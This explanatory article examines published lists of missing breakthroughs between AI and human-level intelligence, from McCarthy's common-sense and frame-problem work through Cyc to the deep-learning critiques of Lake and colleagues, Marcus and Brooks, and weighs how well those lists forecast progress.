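# Lists of missing breakthroughs between AI and human-level intelligence: what they named, what happened, and how well they forecast

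## What a list of missing breakthroughs claims

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. For most of the field's history nobody knew how to build it, but many researchers had views on what was missing, and a good number wrote them down. A gap list is a published list of abilities or ideas that AI lacks and that its author thinks human-level AI requires. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, drew up several over his career. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published theirs in the late 2010s.

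A list of missing breakthroughs is usually also a forecast. The slides for the *final lecture* of a 2021 Berkeley course list four items under "Still missing", followed by "Date unpredictable". The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), to which 75 experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives more detail. It says some researchers think current systems lack causal reasoning, abstraction from limited data, flexible models of the world, and common sense, meaning the everyday knowledge and inference about objects, people and events that people use without effort. These researchers think that larger systems of the same type will not supply these abilities and that only conceptual breakthroughs will, meaning new ideas about how to build intelligence rather than more computing power, data or engineering. The report calls such breakthroughs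 "rare and unpredictable" and says that if AI needs one, it could take many years.

### Deep learning, language models and scaling

The "current systems" in that argument are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies outputs from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. The weights start out random, so the output is noise. Training then goes through a huge number of examples in batches. For each batch, the training program measures how wrong the output is, works out whether increasing each weight slightly would raise or lower the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Deep learning is this procedure applied to networks with many layers.

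Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how training adjusts the weights of an image network, so that the first layers might come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces. This matters a good deal for gap lists, because an engineer can tell what an ordinary program is able to do from its design, but can tell much less about what a neural network will be able to do after training.

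A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Given "17 × 24 =", it assigns a probability to every possible next piece; a program picks one, appends it and runs the network again. The only general way to predict what follows that equals sign is to get the product right. Most current models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism lets the network give more weight to the earlier parts of the text that matter for the next piece. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, and by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that score well more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often do the scoring. Developers have also trained models to write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer, which uses extra computation each time the model is run, called test-time compute.

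Scaling means improving a model mainly by adding computing power, data and parameters (chiefly the weights) to a known method. It became a strategy because the returns were regular. Across many orders of magnitude, a language model's prediction error falls roughly as E + A/C^α, where C is the computing power spent on training, E is a floor that no amount of computing removes, and A and α are constants fitted to past models. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 11 percent of the remaining error above the floor. Developers have been increasing the training compute of the largest models about fivefold a year, according to the 2026 safety report.

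The curve is an observed regularity that isn't guaranteed to hold, and it describes average error, which is a poor guide to when a particular ability will appear. The 2024 report gives the example of adding large numbers, which language models above a certain size could do when asked to go step by step, though no one had programmed them to. Researchers dispute whether such abilities appear suddenly or only seem to because the tests give no credit for near misses. Either way, models can gain a missing ability without anyone having had an idea for how to produce it.

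### The argument in steps

Spelled out for a single entry X, the reasoning behind a gap list runs as follows.

1. People have ability X.
2. Current methods lack X.
3. Human-level AI requires X.
4. X needs a new idea.
5. New ideas arrive unpredictably.
6. So human-level AI is some way off.

Each of these can be false while the others are true.

Suppose an author lists "holding consistent opinions" as a missing breakthrough because a model contradicted itself nine times in a long interview. A colleague then asks a hundred office workers the same questions, and they contradict themselves eleven times on average. People also lack the ability, at least in the form the author imagined. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies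 the idea to tests of grammar, where a critic may demand near-perfect scores from a network while excusing human speakers' mistakes.

The claim that current methods lack X usually rests on a failed test, and tests can mislead. A model asked to answer twelve puzzles about family relationships with a single letter each might write a correct sentence every time and score zero. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who knows the material but fails the exam because of anxiety, and another who passes by cheating. Something similar to the puzzle example happens in real tests. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model that cannot produce the required answer format in a test of false belief (whether it can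 track what a mistaken person thinks) may still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. A second weakness, which may matter more, is that the tests cover current systems but the claim is about methods, and next year's system may use the same method with ten times the data.

Whether human-level AI requires X depends partly on what the work requires and partly on how we define human-level AI. An author might list mental imagery because architects picture a building before they draw it. If a program then designs equally good buildings from tables of coordinates, the work doesn't require mental imagery. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, gave the aim as programs that "solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans", which could include manual skill. Morris and colleagues' 2023 scheme, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises,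 grades general AI by what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. It requires the ability to learn new skills but treats physical ability as optional. Folding laundry could belong on a gap list under McCarthy's wording, but not under Morris and colleagues' scheme.

Suppose a network has read a million recipes but cannot adjust the quantities for seven guests. A critic concludes that it needs a separate module for arithmetic. The developers then train the same network on a hundred million recipes, and it adjusts the quantities correctly. The ability was missing and necessary, but the network gained it without a new idea. Researchers have argued most over whether a missing ability requires a new idea. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of the forecasting literature, still lists this question among the central disagreements. One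 camp expects existing designs to suffice, given enough data, computing power and supporting software, while the other expects to need fundamentally new approaches.

New ideas can also be more predictable than they sound. If the missing idea is a training method that a robotics laboratory published eleven years ago, and it needs only a computer big enough to run it, then forecasters can use the price of chips to predict when it will become practical.

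The conclusion can fail even if every premise holds, because a breakthrough can be unpredictable without being distant. Suppose a list has four missing ideas, and each has the same chance of being found every year, with an average wait of ten years. The chance of finding a given idea within the next year is nearly one in ten. If researchers can look for all four at once, the average wait for the last is about 21 years. If each idea depends on the one before, it is 40 years. Doubling the rate of discovery would halve both averages. A gap list gives the number of missing ideas, but not how fast they are likely to be found or whether they depend on one another.

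Most researchers, McCarthy wrote in 2007, believed that AI needed new fundamental ideas, and "therefore it cannot be predicted" when it would reach human level. In slides from three years earlier, McCarthy (2004) gave the date as "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." In an interview, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, Russell put human-level AI several breakthroughs away but warned that breakthroughs "can happen overnight". His example was the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the extraction of atomic energy on September 11, 1933, one day before Leo Szilard invented the neutron-induced chain reaction. Concluding from a list of missing breakthroughs that human-level AI will not come soon therefore also requires an estimate of how quickly new ideas arrive.

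An entry is correct only if all five premises hold. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the entry has about a one in three chance of being correct. But one correct entry is enough to show that something is still missing, and with ten such entries, again independent, the chance that at least one is correct is 98 percent. So a critic who refutes seven entries out of eight has not shown that human-level AI is near, and the number of entries left does not measure how far away it is. Real entries are not independent, though. If scaling supplies one ability that supposedly needed a new idea, that is a reason to expect it to supply others, and one mistaken belief about what deep learning can do may make most of a list wrong.

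### Abilities, mechanisms and properties

Gap lists tend to mix different kinds of items. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* and Marcus's appraisal of deep learning largely describe what goes on inside a mind or a machine, while other lists mostly name tasks. *Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives five reasons why artificial general intelligence, a common near-synonym for human-level AI, is "still far beyond reach of deep learning". Learning from few examples, transferring knowledge by analogy, and abstract reasoning are abilities. It is less clear whether a system's explaining its own thought process counts as one. Defences against malicious behaviour are a quality one wants in a system whatever its task.

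A missing ability is something a system cannot do, such as understanding a story. Researchers can test for it by setting tasks, though such tests have the problems described above.

A missing mechanism is an internal way of working that the system lacks. The standard example is a causal model, which represents what causes what and lets the system work out what would happen if someone intervened. Marcus's *Deep Learning* (2018) repeats an earlier complaint that deep learning techniques "lack ways of representing causal relationships". Good answers do not refute a claim like this, since a system might reach them another way. The absence of a hand-built component does not prove it either, since training might have produced the mechanism. Brenden Lake and colleagues, in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), were explicit that their "core ingredients" of human intelligence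 might be learned or built in.

Whenever people beat computers at a task, or computers need a great deal of computation to keep up, McCarthy took this to show that programmers do not understand the mechanisms required to do the task efficiently. This is a reasonable inference about programmers' understanding, but if computation is plentiful, it is a weaker one about what a machine needs.

A missing property concerns how a system performs across many occasions, and the usual example is reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) show how reliability can differ from ability in AI agents, which are models that act through software tools with little supervision. For one of their measures, consistency, they run each task several times, calculate (2p − 1)² from the share p of runs that succeed, and average the results over tasks. An agent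 that always solves five tasks out of ten and never solves the other five has a consistency of 1, while an agent that solves every task on half its attempts has a consistency of 0, though both have a success rate of 50 percent. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Common sense has appeared on lists with three different meanings: that a machine cannot answer everyday questions, that it has no internal model of the everyday world, or that it usually answers well but occasionally says something absurd. People often disagree about whether an entry still stands because they interpret it in different ways.

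### What can become of an entry

An entry on a gap list can meet one of four fates.

- Met by a new idea: AI now has what the entry named, thanks to a method that researchers did not have, or could not get to work, when the list appeared.
- Met by scaling: AI now has it, and the gain came mainly from more computing power, data and parameters applied to a method already in use.
- Bypassed: AI does the work for which the author thought the entry necessary, but without the thing named.
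- Still open: AI has neither acquired it nor managed without it.

Chess is a clear example of a bypass. Programs reached grandmaster level, in McCarthy's words, by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". He was not pleased, and compared the result to geneticists breeding fruit flies for racing. He considered the scientific question still open. But the forecast that programs would not reach grandmaster level without the human mechanisms was wrong, and anyone forecasting when machines will do a job has to count a bypass as a closed gap.

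One remark can contain two entries, an ability and a mechanism, as McCarthy's 2007 comment on Go does. He called Go programs "very bad players" and suggested that this was because a player has to divide a Go position mentally into parts, analyse them separately and then consider how they interact. He added that people also do this in chess, but chess programs take the position as a whole and make up for the missing mechanism with computation. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of all time, using deep neural networks and a search that samples promising lines of play. A new combination of ideas had produced the ability, although no one had programmed AlphaGo to divide positions into parts. Its victory does not settle whether its networks learned to do something similar.

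The line between a new idea and scaling is the hardest to draw. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described long chains of reasoning at the time of use as "a new type of scaling". A year later, its successor credited "new techniques" applied after initial training. Both descriptions fit, since developers used far more computation and had to learn how to train a model to use it well. A workable test is whether a competent researcher, on the day the list came out, could have met the entry if told only to "use the same method on a much bigger computer". If so, scaling met it. If the researcher would have needed the method explained, a new idea met it, even if the idea was small and the computer enormous.

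## 1956 to 2007: McCarthy and the problem of common sense

Before AI had held its first conference, its founders listed what machines lacked. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for two months and ten people to work out how machines could use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on one or more of these in a single summer. They granted that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small to simulate much of what a brain does, but they saw the major obstacle as "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". Most later lists also treat a lack of ideas as a bigger obstacle than a lack of hardware.

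In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Marvin Minsky, one of the proposers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, sorted the field's problems into five areas: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. A program that can check a proposed solution can in principle solve the problem by trying every candidate, but in chess that means some 10¹²⁰ possibilities, too many even for a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy. The next three areas are ways to search less. A program can use pattern recognition to identify what kind of problem it faces, and so which methods are worth trying. Learning uses what worked before to guide the search, and planning replaces the search with a much smaller one. Induction covers building a model of the environment, which Minsky thought a machine would need to handle broad classes of problems.

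Minsky also discussed hill-climbing, in which a program slightly changes each of its adjustable numbers, sees which changes improve the result, and moves the numbers in that direction. He liked that the effort grows only in proportion to how many numbers there are. But on hard problems he expected that small changes would mostly make no difference, and he doubted that any one simple mechanism would produce an efficient, general problem solver. Deep learning trains networks in a similar way, by adjusting their numbers in the direction that reduces error. Minsky therefore underrated an ancestor of the method that later did most to advance his second and third areas, pattern recognition and learning. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* that these two areas had "clearly moved beyond search".

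### The advice taker

McCarthy complained that programs could prove theorems and play checkers, but none could do everyday verbal reasoning that almost anyone finds trivial. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), he proposed an "advice taker", a program that people would improve by telling it things in sentences of formal logic. He defined a program as having common sense if it automatically deduces "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it is told and what it already knows.

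McCarthy's emphasis on telling came from an argument about learning. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned by adjusting how much weight it gave to various features of a position, but it could not discover an abstract principle of play. McCarthy thought a machine could discover an abstraction only if it could represent that abstraction fairly simply. He saw two difficulties with networks of artificial nerve cells: interesting behaviours are extremely rare among all those a network could have, and a small change at a high level of abstraction has no simple counterpart in the wiring. He concluded that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it.

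McCarthy listed five features that a system would need to develop human-level intelligence: a way to represent any behaviour, a simple way to express interesting changes in behaviour, the ability to improve nearly everything about itself (including how it improves), some notion of partial success, and reusable subroutines. The advice taker mainly addressed the second.

His worked example was a trip to the airport. The program starts with 17 premises, including that I am at my desk, that the desk and the car are at home, and that home and the airport are in the same county. Other premises are that one can walk around the home and drive around the county, and that I want to be at the airport. From these the program should deduce that the first step is to walk to the car.

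The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said the paper belonged in a Journal of Half-Baked Ideas. He asked whether a taxi might be cheaper and when the flight left. His main objection was that a machine with millions of facts in memory would have to pick out the few relevant to the problem, and McCarthy had put off explaining how. McCarthy replied that the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that once researchers had solved those, they could easily add complexity. Bar-Hillel was right on this point. Half a century later, researchers were still struggling to formalise examples of about this size.

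### An unbounded supply of relevant facts

In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, a 1996 talk he published in 2007, McCarthy put something close to Bar-Hillel's question at the centre of his list. He argued that almost all AI programs worked in a "bounded informatic situation", where a person has decided beforehand what to take into account. An astronomer can compute a comet's path from gravity alone, but if gas escaping from the comet turns out to matter, someone has to write a new theory. People live in what McCarthy called the common sense informatic situation, where they never have all the facts and nothing limits in advance which facts may be relevant.

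He illustrated this with an exam question about how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The intended answer is to measure the air pressure at the bottom and the top, then multiply the difference by the ratio of the density of mercury to that of air. If the mercury stands 4 millimetres lower on the roof, the building is about 45 metres high. But a student could also drop the barometer and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, lower it on a string, offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer, or ignore it and count the storeys. A grader can judge all of these answers, but nobody could have listed beforehand the knowledge needed to judge them.

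Coping with this situation requires several further abilities. One is nonmonotonic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions that new information can overturn. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. But someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, and gives this up on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. McCarthy's technique for reproducing this, circumscription, uses a rule such as

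bird(x) ∧ ¬abnormal(x) → flies(x)

and then assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. Penguins count as abnormal, so the news about Tweety blocks the conclusion. In an interview, McCarthy (1987), in *AI: The Second Wave*, called nonmonotonic reasoning the most important logical idea that AI had contributed.

An approximate concept has no exact boundary. There is no correct answer to whether certain rocks are part of Mount Everest, but Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay definitely climbed it in 1953. McCarthy therefore thought that a machine must be able to reach firm conclusions using such concepts, and that trying to define them precisely first is a waste of time.

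The same sentence can also be true in one context and false in another. "Holmes was a judge" is true in American legal history, but in American literary history "Holmes" refers to a poet, the judge's father. A reasoner has to step outside both contexts to state how the two men were related. McCarthy used this example in his 2004 slides to show why he wanted formalised contexts, which a logical language can name and make statements about.

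McCarthy used "introspection" to mean a system's ability to observe its own mental state. For example, a person who is asked what a stranger across the street had for breakfast realises at once that thinking harder won't help. McCarthy thought a machine would need introspection at least to judge how well it was using its thinking time, a problem researchers now call metareasoning.

Elaboration tolerance is the ability to take in a new fact without starting again. In a well-known puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on either bank. A program can solve this quickly if the programmer describes each position by the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the near bank. If one of the missionaries is Jesus Christ, who can walk on water, a person can just add that fact. The program cannot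 represent it, because it counts missionaries without distinguishing between them, so the programmer must redesign it. McCarthy collected about 25 such variations.

McCarthy saw the largest qualitative gap in heuristics, the rules of thumb that keep a search short, and thought that computers' enormous speed disguised it. In 1959 he had hoped that people could give the advice taker its heuristics as ordinary sentences. Nearly forty years later, he admitted that nobody had managed to start on this.

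### A small case of the frame problem

The frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is how to avoid having to state everything that an action leaves unchanged. Write Result(a, s) for the situation that follows when someone does action a in situation s. A rule for moving blocks might then be

Clear(b, s) ∧ Clear(c, s) → On(b, c, Result(Move(b, c), s))

In words, if blocks b and c have nothing on top of them, then moving b onto c puts b on c.

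Suppose blocks A, B and C stand separately on a table, all clear, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The program first considers moving B onto C. The rule lets it prove that B is then on C. Next it wants to put A on B, so it has to show that A and B are clear in the new situation. They were clear before, but no rule says that they still are. As far as the axioms go, moving B might have dropped a brick on A. The program cannot prove that its obvious plan works until someone adds

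Clear(x, s) ∧ x ≠ c → Clear(x, Result(Move(b, c), s))

Under this "frame axiom", moving b onto c leaves every clear block clear except c. If the blocks' colours matter, the program needs another axiom stating that moving blocks does not change their colour. In the worst case, it needs a separate axiom for every pair of an action and a property that the action doesn't change. A hundred kinds of action and a thousand properties could require nearly 100,000 axioms.

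An obvious remedy is a nonmonotonic rule that everything stays as it was unless something implies a change. McCarthy tried to express this rule through circumscription, by assuming as few changes as possible. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott gave a counterexample in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a victim. We expect the gun to stay loaded during the wait and the victim to die. But the rule equally allows a story in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the victim lives, because both stories keep unexplained changes to a minimum. Researchers repaired such theories by stating explicitly what causes what, and by 2004 McCarthy considered the frame problem "significantly solved".

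Two related problems arose alongside the frame problem. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every precondition of an action. McCarthy pointed out, for example, that a travel agent does not remind customers to wear clothes to the airport. The ramification problem concerns an action's side effects, such as a box's contents moving when someone moves the box.

### Which entries depend on logic

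The frame problem in the blocks example arises only for a system that derives the results of actions from explicit statements. A neural network that predicts what happens next has no axioms, so it needs no frame axioms. It still has to predict what an action leaves unchanged, and it may get this wrong.

McCarthy separated most of his list from his method. The abstract of a related talk, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI* (McCarthy, 1998), describes the remaining tasks as "independent of the AI methodology chosen". In the published version of the 1996 talk, McCarthy wrote that his points about approximate concepts, nonmonotonic reasoning and elaboration tolerance hold whether a system uses logic, human language or something else. The 2004 slides also apply a similar list, including self-awareness, to neural networks. Contexts belong partly to the list and partly to the method, since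 any system must work out which Holmes a sentence is about, but only a logic-based one needs formal names for contexts. Circumscription is one way to get nonmonotonic reasoning in logic, and other systems may withdraw a conclusion without it.

The general part of the list consists mostly of abilities, which a system could have without using any of McCarthy's logic. He also doubted that a human-level program would contain a separate structure for each item on the list.

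### Cyc

McCarthy's summary of what was missing began with common sense knowledge of the world. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down, at a Texas research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's plan to build intelligent computers. Lenat was already known for the Automated Mathematician, a program that rediscovered addition, multiplication and prime numbers when he left it running for several nights (George Johnson, *Machinery of the Mind*, 1984).

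Lenat's staff wrote facts and rules too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that people who die stay dead, in a formal language based on logic. An inference program then combined them to answer questions. To stop the statements from contradicting one another, the staff divided them into contexts, an idea that came partly from McCarthy through his student R. V. Guha. For example, vampires could exist in the context of *Dracula* but not in the real world. Lenat expected that after about a decade of this work, Cyc would know enough to learn mostly by reading.

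Cyc never got that far. By the time Lenat died in 2023, the project had taken roughly 2,000 person-years and Cyc held about 30 million statements. Businesses and government agencies had paid for applications, but people still had to supply most of its knowledge. Bar-Hillel's objection also applied to Cyc, and its engineers wrote more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules so that it could find the relevant statements in a reasonable time.

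Cyc was an attempt at scaling that used human labour instead of computing power. In his 2004 slides, McCarthy asked whether human-level AI would come from more of the same, such as computers a thousand times faster, more Cyc axioms of the same kind, or bigger neural nets, and answered "No". He was right about Cyc, but his answer on neural nets looks much weaker now that language models handle everyday questions, including Winograd schemas, which are pronoun puzzles meant to require common sense. He did allow in the same slides that neural nets "should work eventually" if researchers took a more general approach.

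### 1.7 Einsteins

Early researchers often expected success within their own careers. Muehlhauser's (2016) study of old AI forecasts includes a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered, 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and another 32 percent expected them within 50 years, or by 2022.

McCarthy was vaguer. Muehlhauser quotes a 1977 article in which McCarthy said that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs" and added, "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". He said the Einsteins had to come first and the work would take five to 500 years. In 1984 he told Johnson that perhaps "all we lack is one Einstein", but that AI was more likely to resemble genetics, which took about a century to get from Mendel's peas to the structure of DNA. In 1987, in *AI: The Second Wave*, he repeated the range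 of five to 500 years and said that researchers had not even formulated some of the conceptual problems.

McCarthy still gave the same range, 5 to 500 years, in 2004. He gave no best guess within it, but its geometric midpoint is 50 years (ten times 5 and a tenth of 500), which would be 2027 counting from 1977 or 2054 counting from 2004. A forecaster can consistently repeat the same range for 27 years if breakthroughs arrive at random and none of the required ones has arrived. If that was his reasoning, McCarthy thought that nothing AI had achieved since 1977 had brought human-level AI any closer.

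## 2015 to 2019: lists drawn up against deep learning

The lists of the late 2010s mostly addressed a single method, deep learning, because it had started to work, whereas McCarthy's lists had named things that every known method lacked. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network with 60 million weights on about a million labelled photographs. It made little more than half as many errors as the previous best system on ImageNet, a test that involves identifying which of a thousand kinds of object a photograph shows. Neural networks soon became the main method in speech recognition too. In 2015 the laboratory DeepMind reported a method for training neural networks to play Atari video games using only the screen and the score. The networks matched or beat a professional player on 29 of 49 games. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol the next year.

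Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of deep learning, wrote in 2016 that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. In 2017, however, Hinton said he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each weight, because it depended on labelled data. The critics who published lists accepted deep learning's results but doubted that a network learns the same thing from a task as a person does. They therefore doubted that the method would carry over to other tasks.

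### Six ingredients of human thought

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* contrasts two ways to learn. In pattern recognition, a system finds features that predict a label or a reward. In model building, it models the causes of what it observes, and can then use that model to explain, imagine and plan. Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman thought that people rely on model building and that deep learning had mostly achieved pattern recognition. They named six ingredients that would close the gap.

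Two of the missing ingredients appear in infancy, the first being intuitive physics. By the age of two months, babies expect objects to persist, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through one another. "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" suggested that people run a rough simulation in their heads, like the physics engine of a video game. The same simulation of a tower of blocks can predict whether it will fall, which way, and what would happen if someone bumped the table or the blocks were made of lead. PhysNet, a network from Facebook, could judge from a picture whether a tower would fall, and did as well as people on real photographs. But it needed at least 100,000 training scenes to learn that one judgment, for towers of two to four blocks.

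The second is intuitive psychology, the understanding that others have goals and beliefs. Suppose A walks towards a box and B steps in the way. B seems to be hindering A, but if the box holds something dangerous and A doesn't know, B is protecting A. If A knows and wants it anyway, B is being paternalistic. A system that relies on visible cues needs another exception for each variation, while one that represents what A and B want and believe can interpret them all.

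Three more ingredients concern learning. Compositionality means building new ideas from familiar parts, as when someone sees an unfamiliar vehicle as two wheels, a platform, a post and handlebars. Causality means modelling how what one observes came about. For example, "flammable" is equally true of wood and banknotes, but people associate it more with wood because of what they use wood for. Learning-to-learn means learning new tasks faster because one has already learned related ones.

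The last ingredient is speed. Rich models are slow to use, yet people understand a new scene in a fraction of a second. Lake and colleagues proposed that the brain trains fast pattern recognisers to predict the results of its slower reasoning, so they thought neural networks could be part of a humanlike machine.

Much of their evidence compares how much experience people and networks need. Their main examples are handwritten characters and the Atari game Frostbite, but Go shows the difference too. AlphaGo started from 160,000 human games and then learned from perhaps 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had probably played about 50,000 in his life. A reviewer objected that people come to a new task with years of related experience, while the network starts from nothing. The four agreed, and said they were arguing that a humanlike machine needs that rich starting point too.

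They also thought it worth exploring whether far more data and computing power would supply the ingredients, but doubted that this was realistic. Training adjusts the weights of a network whose structure researchers have already fixed, whereas evolution also searched over structures. If the ingredients require a different structure, no amount of training will produce them. Scaling could fail in this way, but the argument gives little reason to think that the structures already in use were too rigid.

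### Marcus's ten limits

Marcus had been publishing doubts about neural networks since the 1990s. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which he posted in January 2018, lists ten limits of the method "thus far".

1. It needs a great deal of data. People who hear that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 can say at once whether they have one. Networks could not learn from a definition and worked best with thousands or even billions of examples.
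2. It is shallow and transfers poorly. A system that had learned the Atari game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle.
3. It has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a clause. Lake and Marco Baroni had just found that networks failed badly when they had to recombine familiar parts systematically.
4. It struggles with open-ended inference. Systems could find an answer that a passage stated outright, but did far worse when they had to combine sentences or add background knowledge.
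5. It is not transparent. Developers can identify a network's millions of parameters only by their position in it, which is a problem if a doctor wants to know the reason for a diagnosis.
6. It makes little use of prior knowledge. PhysNet's developers gave it no laws of physics. As far as Marcus knew, nobody had even tried deep learning on questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.
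7. It cannot inherently tell causation from correlation. A network easily learns that taller children know more words, but less easily that growing up explains both.
8. It presumes a stable world. Marcus's warning was Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches, did well at first and then missed the peak of the 2013 season.
9. Its answers cannot be fully trusted. Networks had mistaken a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. When researchers inserted distracting sentences into passages, the average accuracy of 16 question-answering models fell from 75 to 36 percent.
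10. It is hard to engineer with. Aircraft designers combine parts whose performance they can guarantee, but nobody could guarantee how a trained network would behave on unfamiliar data.

Marcus thought many of these limits arose because networks do well between their training examples and badly beyond them. He illustrated this with an experiment from 1997, in which he trained small networks to output whatever binary number they received, using only even numbers. The networks then handled some new even numbers correctly but failed on all the odd ones. Given 15 (1111), for example, they returned 14 (1110). Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had never seen a 1 in the last place, but a person would still have guessed that the rule was to copy the input.

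If Marcus was right about the common cause, his ten entries are closer to one, and removing that cause would remove several limits together. A method that extrapolates could do this, as could training data so broad that few questions fall outside it. Marcus granted that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique, but he doubted that widening the data artificially would help much with language.

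The limits also differ in how much they matter for human-level AI. People lack the transparency described in the fifth limit, since nobody can read a doctor's reasons from the doctor's neurons. Marcus left open how much transparency would matter in the long run.

He wanted to keep deep learning, and his four proposals for going beyond it included combining it with symbolic AI, the tradition of McCarthy's logic, in which a rule such as f = ma works for any values of its variables. He also suggested borrowing from psychology, especially from what infants seem to know at birth, and setting harder challenges, such as answering open-ended questions about any video or having a robot assemble IKEA shelves from the instructions.

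The fourth was unsupervised learning, meaning learning without labels. Marcus wanted a particular kind, in which machines set their own goals, like a child who decides to climb through the back of a chair. Hinton and Yann LeCun, who directed Facebook's AI research, also favoured unsupervised learning. LeCun proposed training a network to predict the next frame of a film, so that the film itself provides the right answers. Marcus found this useful but did not see it as progress towards open-ended inference. Language models learn from text much as LeCun proposed that networks learn from film.

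In another paper that month, Marcus listed ten things he thought developers should build into AI systems, including representations of objects, operations over variables, causality and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. The book *Rebooting AI* (2019), which he wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, focused more on what to build and less on the faults of deep learning. They wanted developers to start with frameworks for time, space, causality, objects and people, add ways to reason with them, and then have the system build on both as it learns.

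### Brooks's seven hard things

Unlike Marcus, who started from a method, Brooks started from jobs that an AI might do. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (2018), he imagines a robot that looks after an elderly person at home and a program that plans facilities such as a dialysis ward. He then picks seven capabilities that they would need and that AI could "hardly do at all".

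The first item on Brooks's list is real perception. A few pieces of tape made one car's vision system read a stop sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know stop signs are red. A red surface does not always produce red pixels, but human vision corrects for the lighting. Brooks guessed that people have about a hundred such tricks.

The second item is manipulation. In 2017 his company was selling a robot hand with two parallel fingers that slide together, the same basic design as one he had programmed in 1977. Yet a person using a cheap two-fingered plastic reach-grabber is more dexterous than any robot. This suggests that much of what was missing was control of the hand.

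The third is reading a book. Writers leave out whatever they expect every reader to know, so a machine needs to know it too. Brooks did not accept exam results as evidence of understanding. A program by James Slagle had outperformed MIT students at calculus in 1961, but Brooks was still confident that it would be more than fifty years before any AI met the requirements for an MIT degree.

The fourth capability is diagnosing and repairing things. Brooks knew of no robot that would notice if the roof blew off the house it was in. He thought people diagnose faults by running a loose simulation of the world, much like the one Lake and colleagues describe. The fifth capability, relating the behaviour of people and robots to maps, needs similar simulations of how people would move through a building. He considered this fifth capability the closest of the seven to being achieved.

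The sixth is writing or debugging a computer program. Brooks wrote a one-line procedure that reverses a list, replaced all its meaningful names with single letters and sent it to two colleagues. One guessed that it stepped through a list, and the other worked out what it did. When he restored the names, both found it straightforward. He concluded that much of a program's meaning lies in names and comments, which make no difference to the computer and which automatic debugging tools mostly ignored. He thought AI that could read and improve code was very far off, "not even in the same galaxy".

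The last item on Brooks's list is bonding with humans, which he called speculative. In the late 1990s his student Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robot head that followed motion, made eye contact and responded to tone of voice. One visitor, unaware that it understood no words, took turns talking with it and showed it his watch. People evidently need little encouragement to bond with a robot, but Brooks was asking about empathy in both directions.

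Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now* (2018), set four goals for research:

- recognising objects as well as a two-year-old, who can see that an oddly shaped chair is a chair and that a rock will do as one
- following speech as well as a child of four, who can keep up with a conversation among several people
- using its hands as well as a child of six, who can tie shoelaces and eat with chopsticks
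- reading other people as well as a child of eight, who knows that someone who didn't see a toy being moved will look for it in the old place

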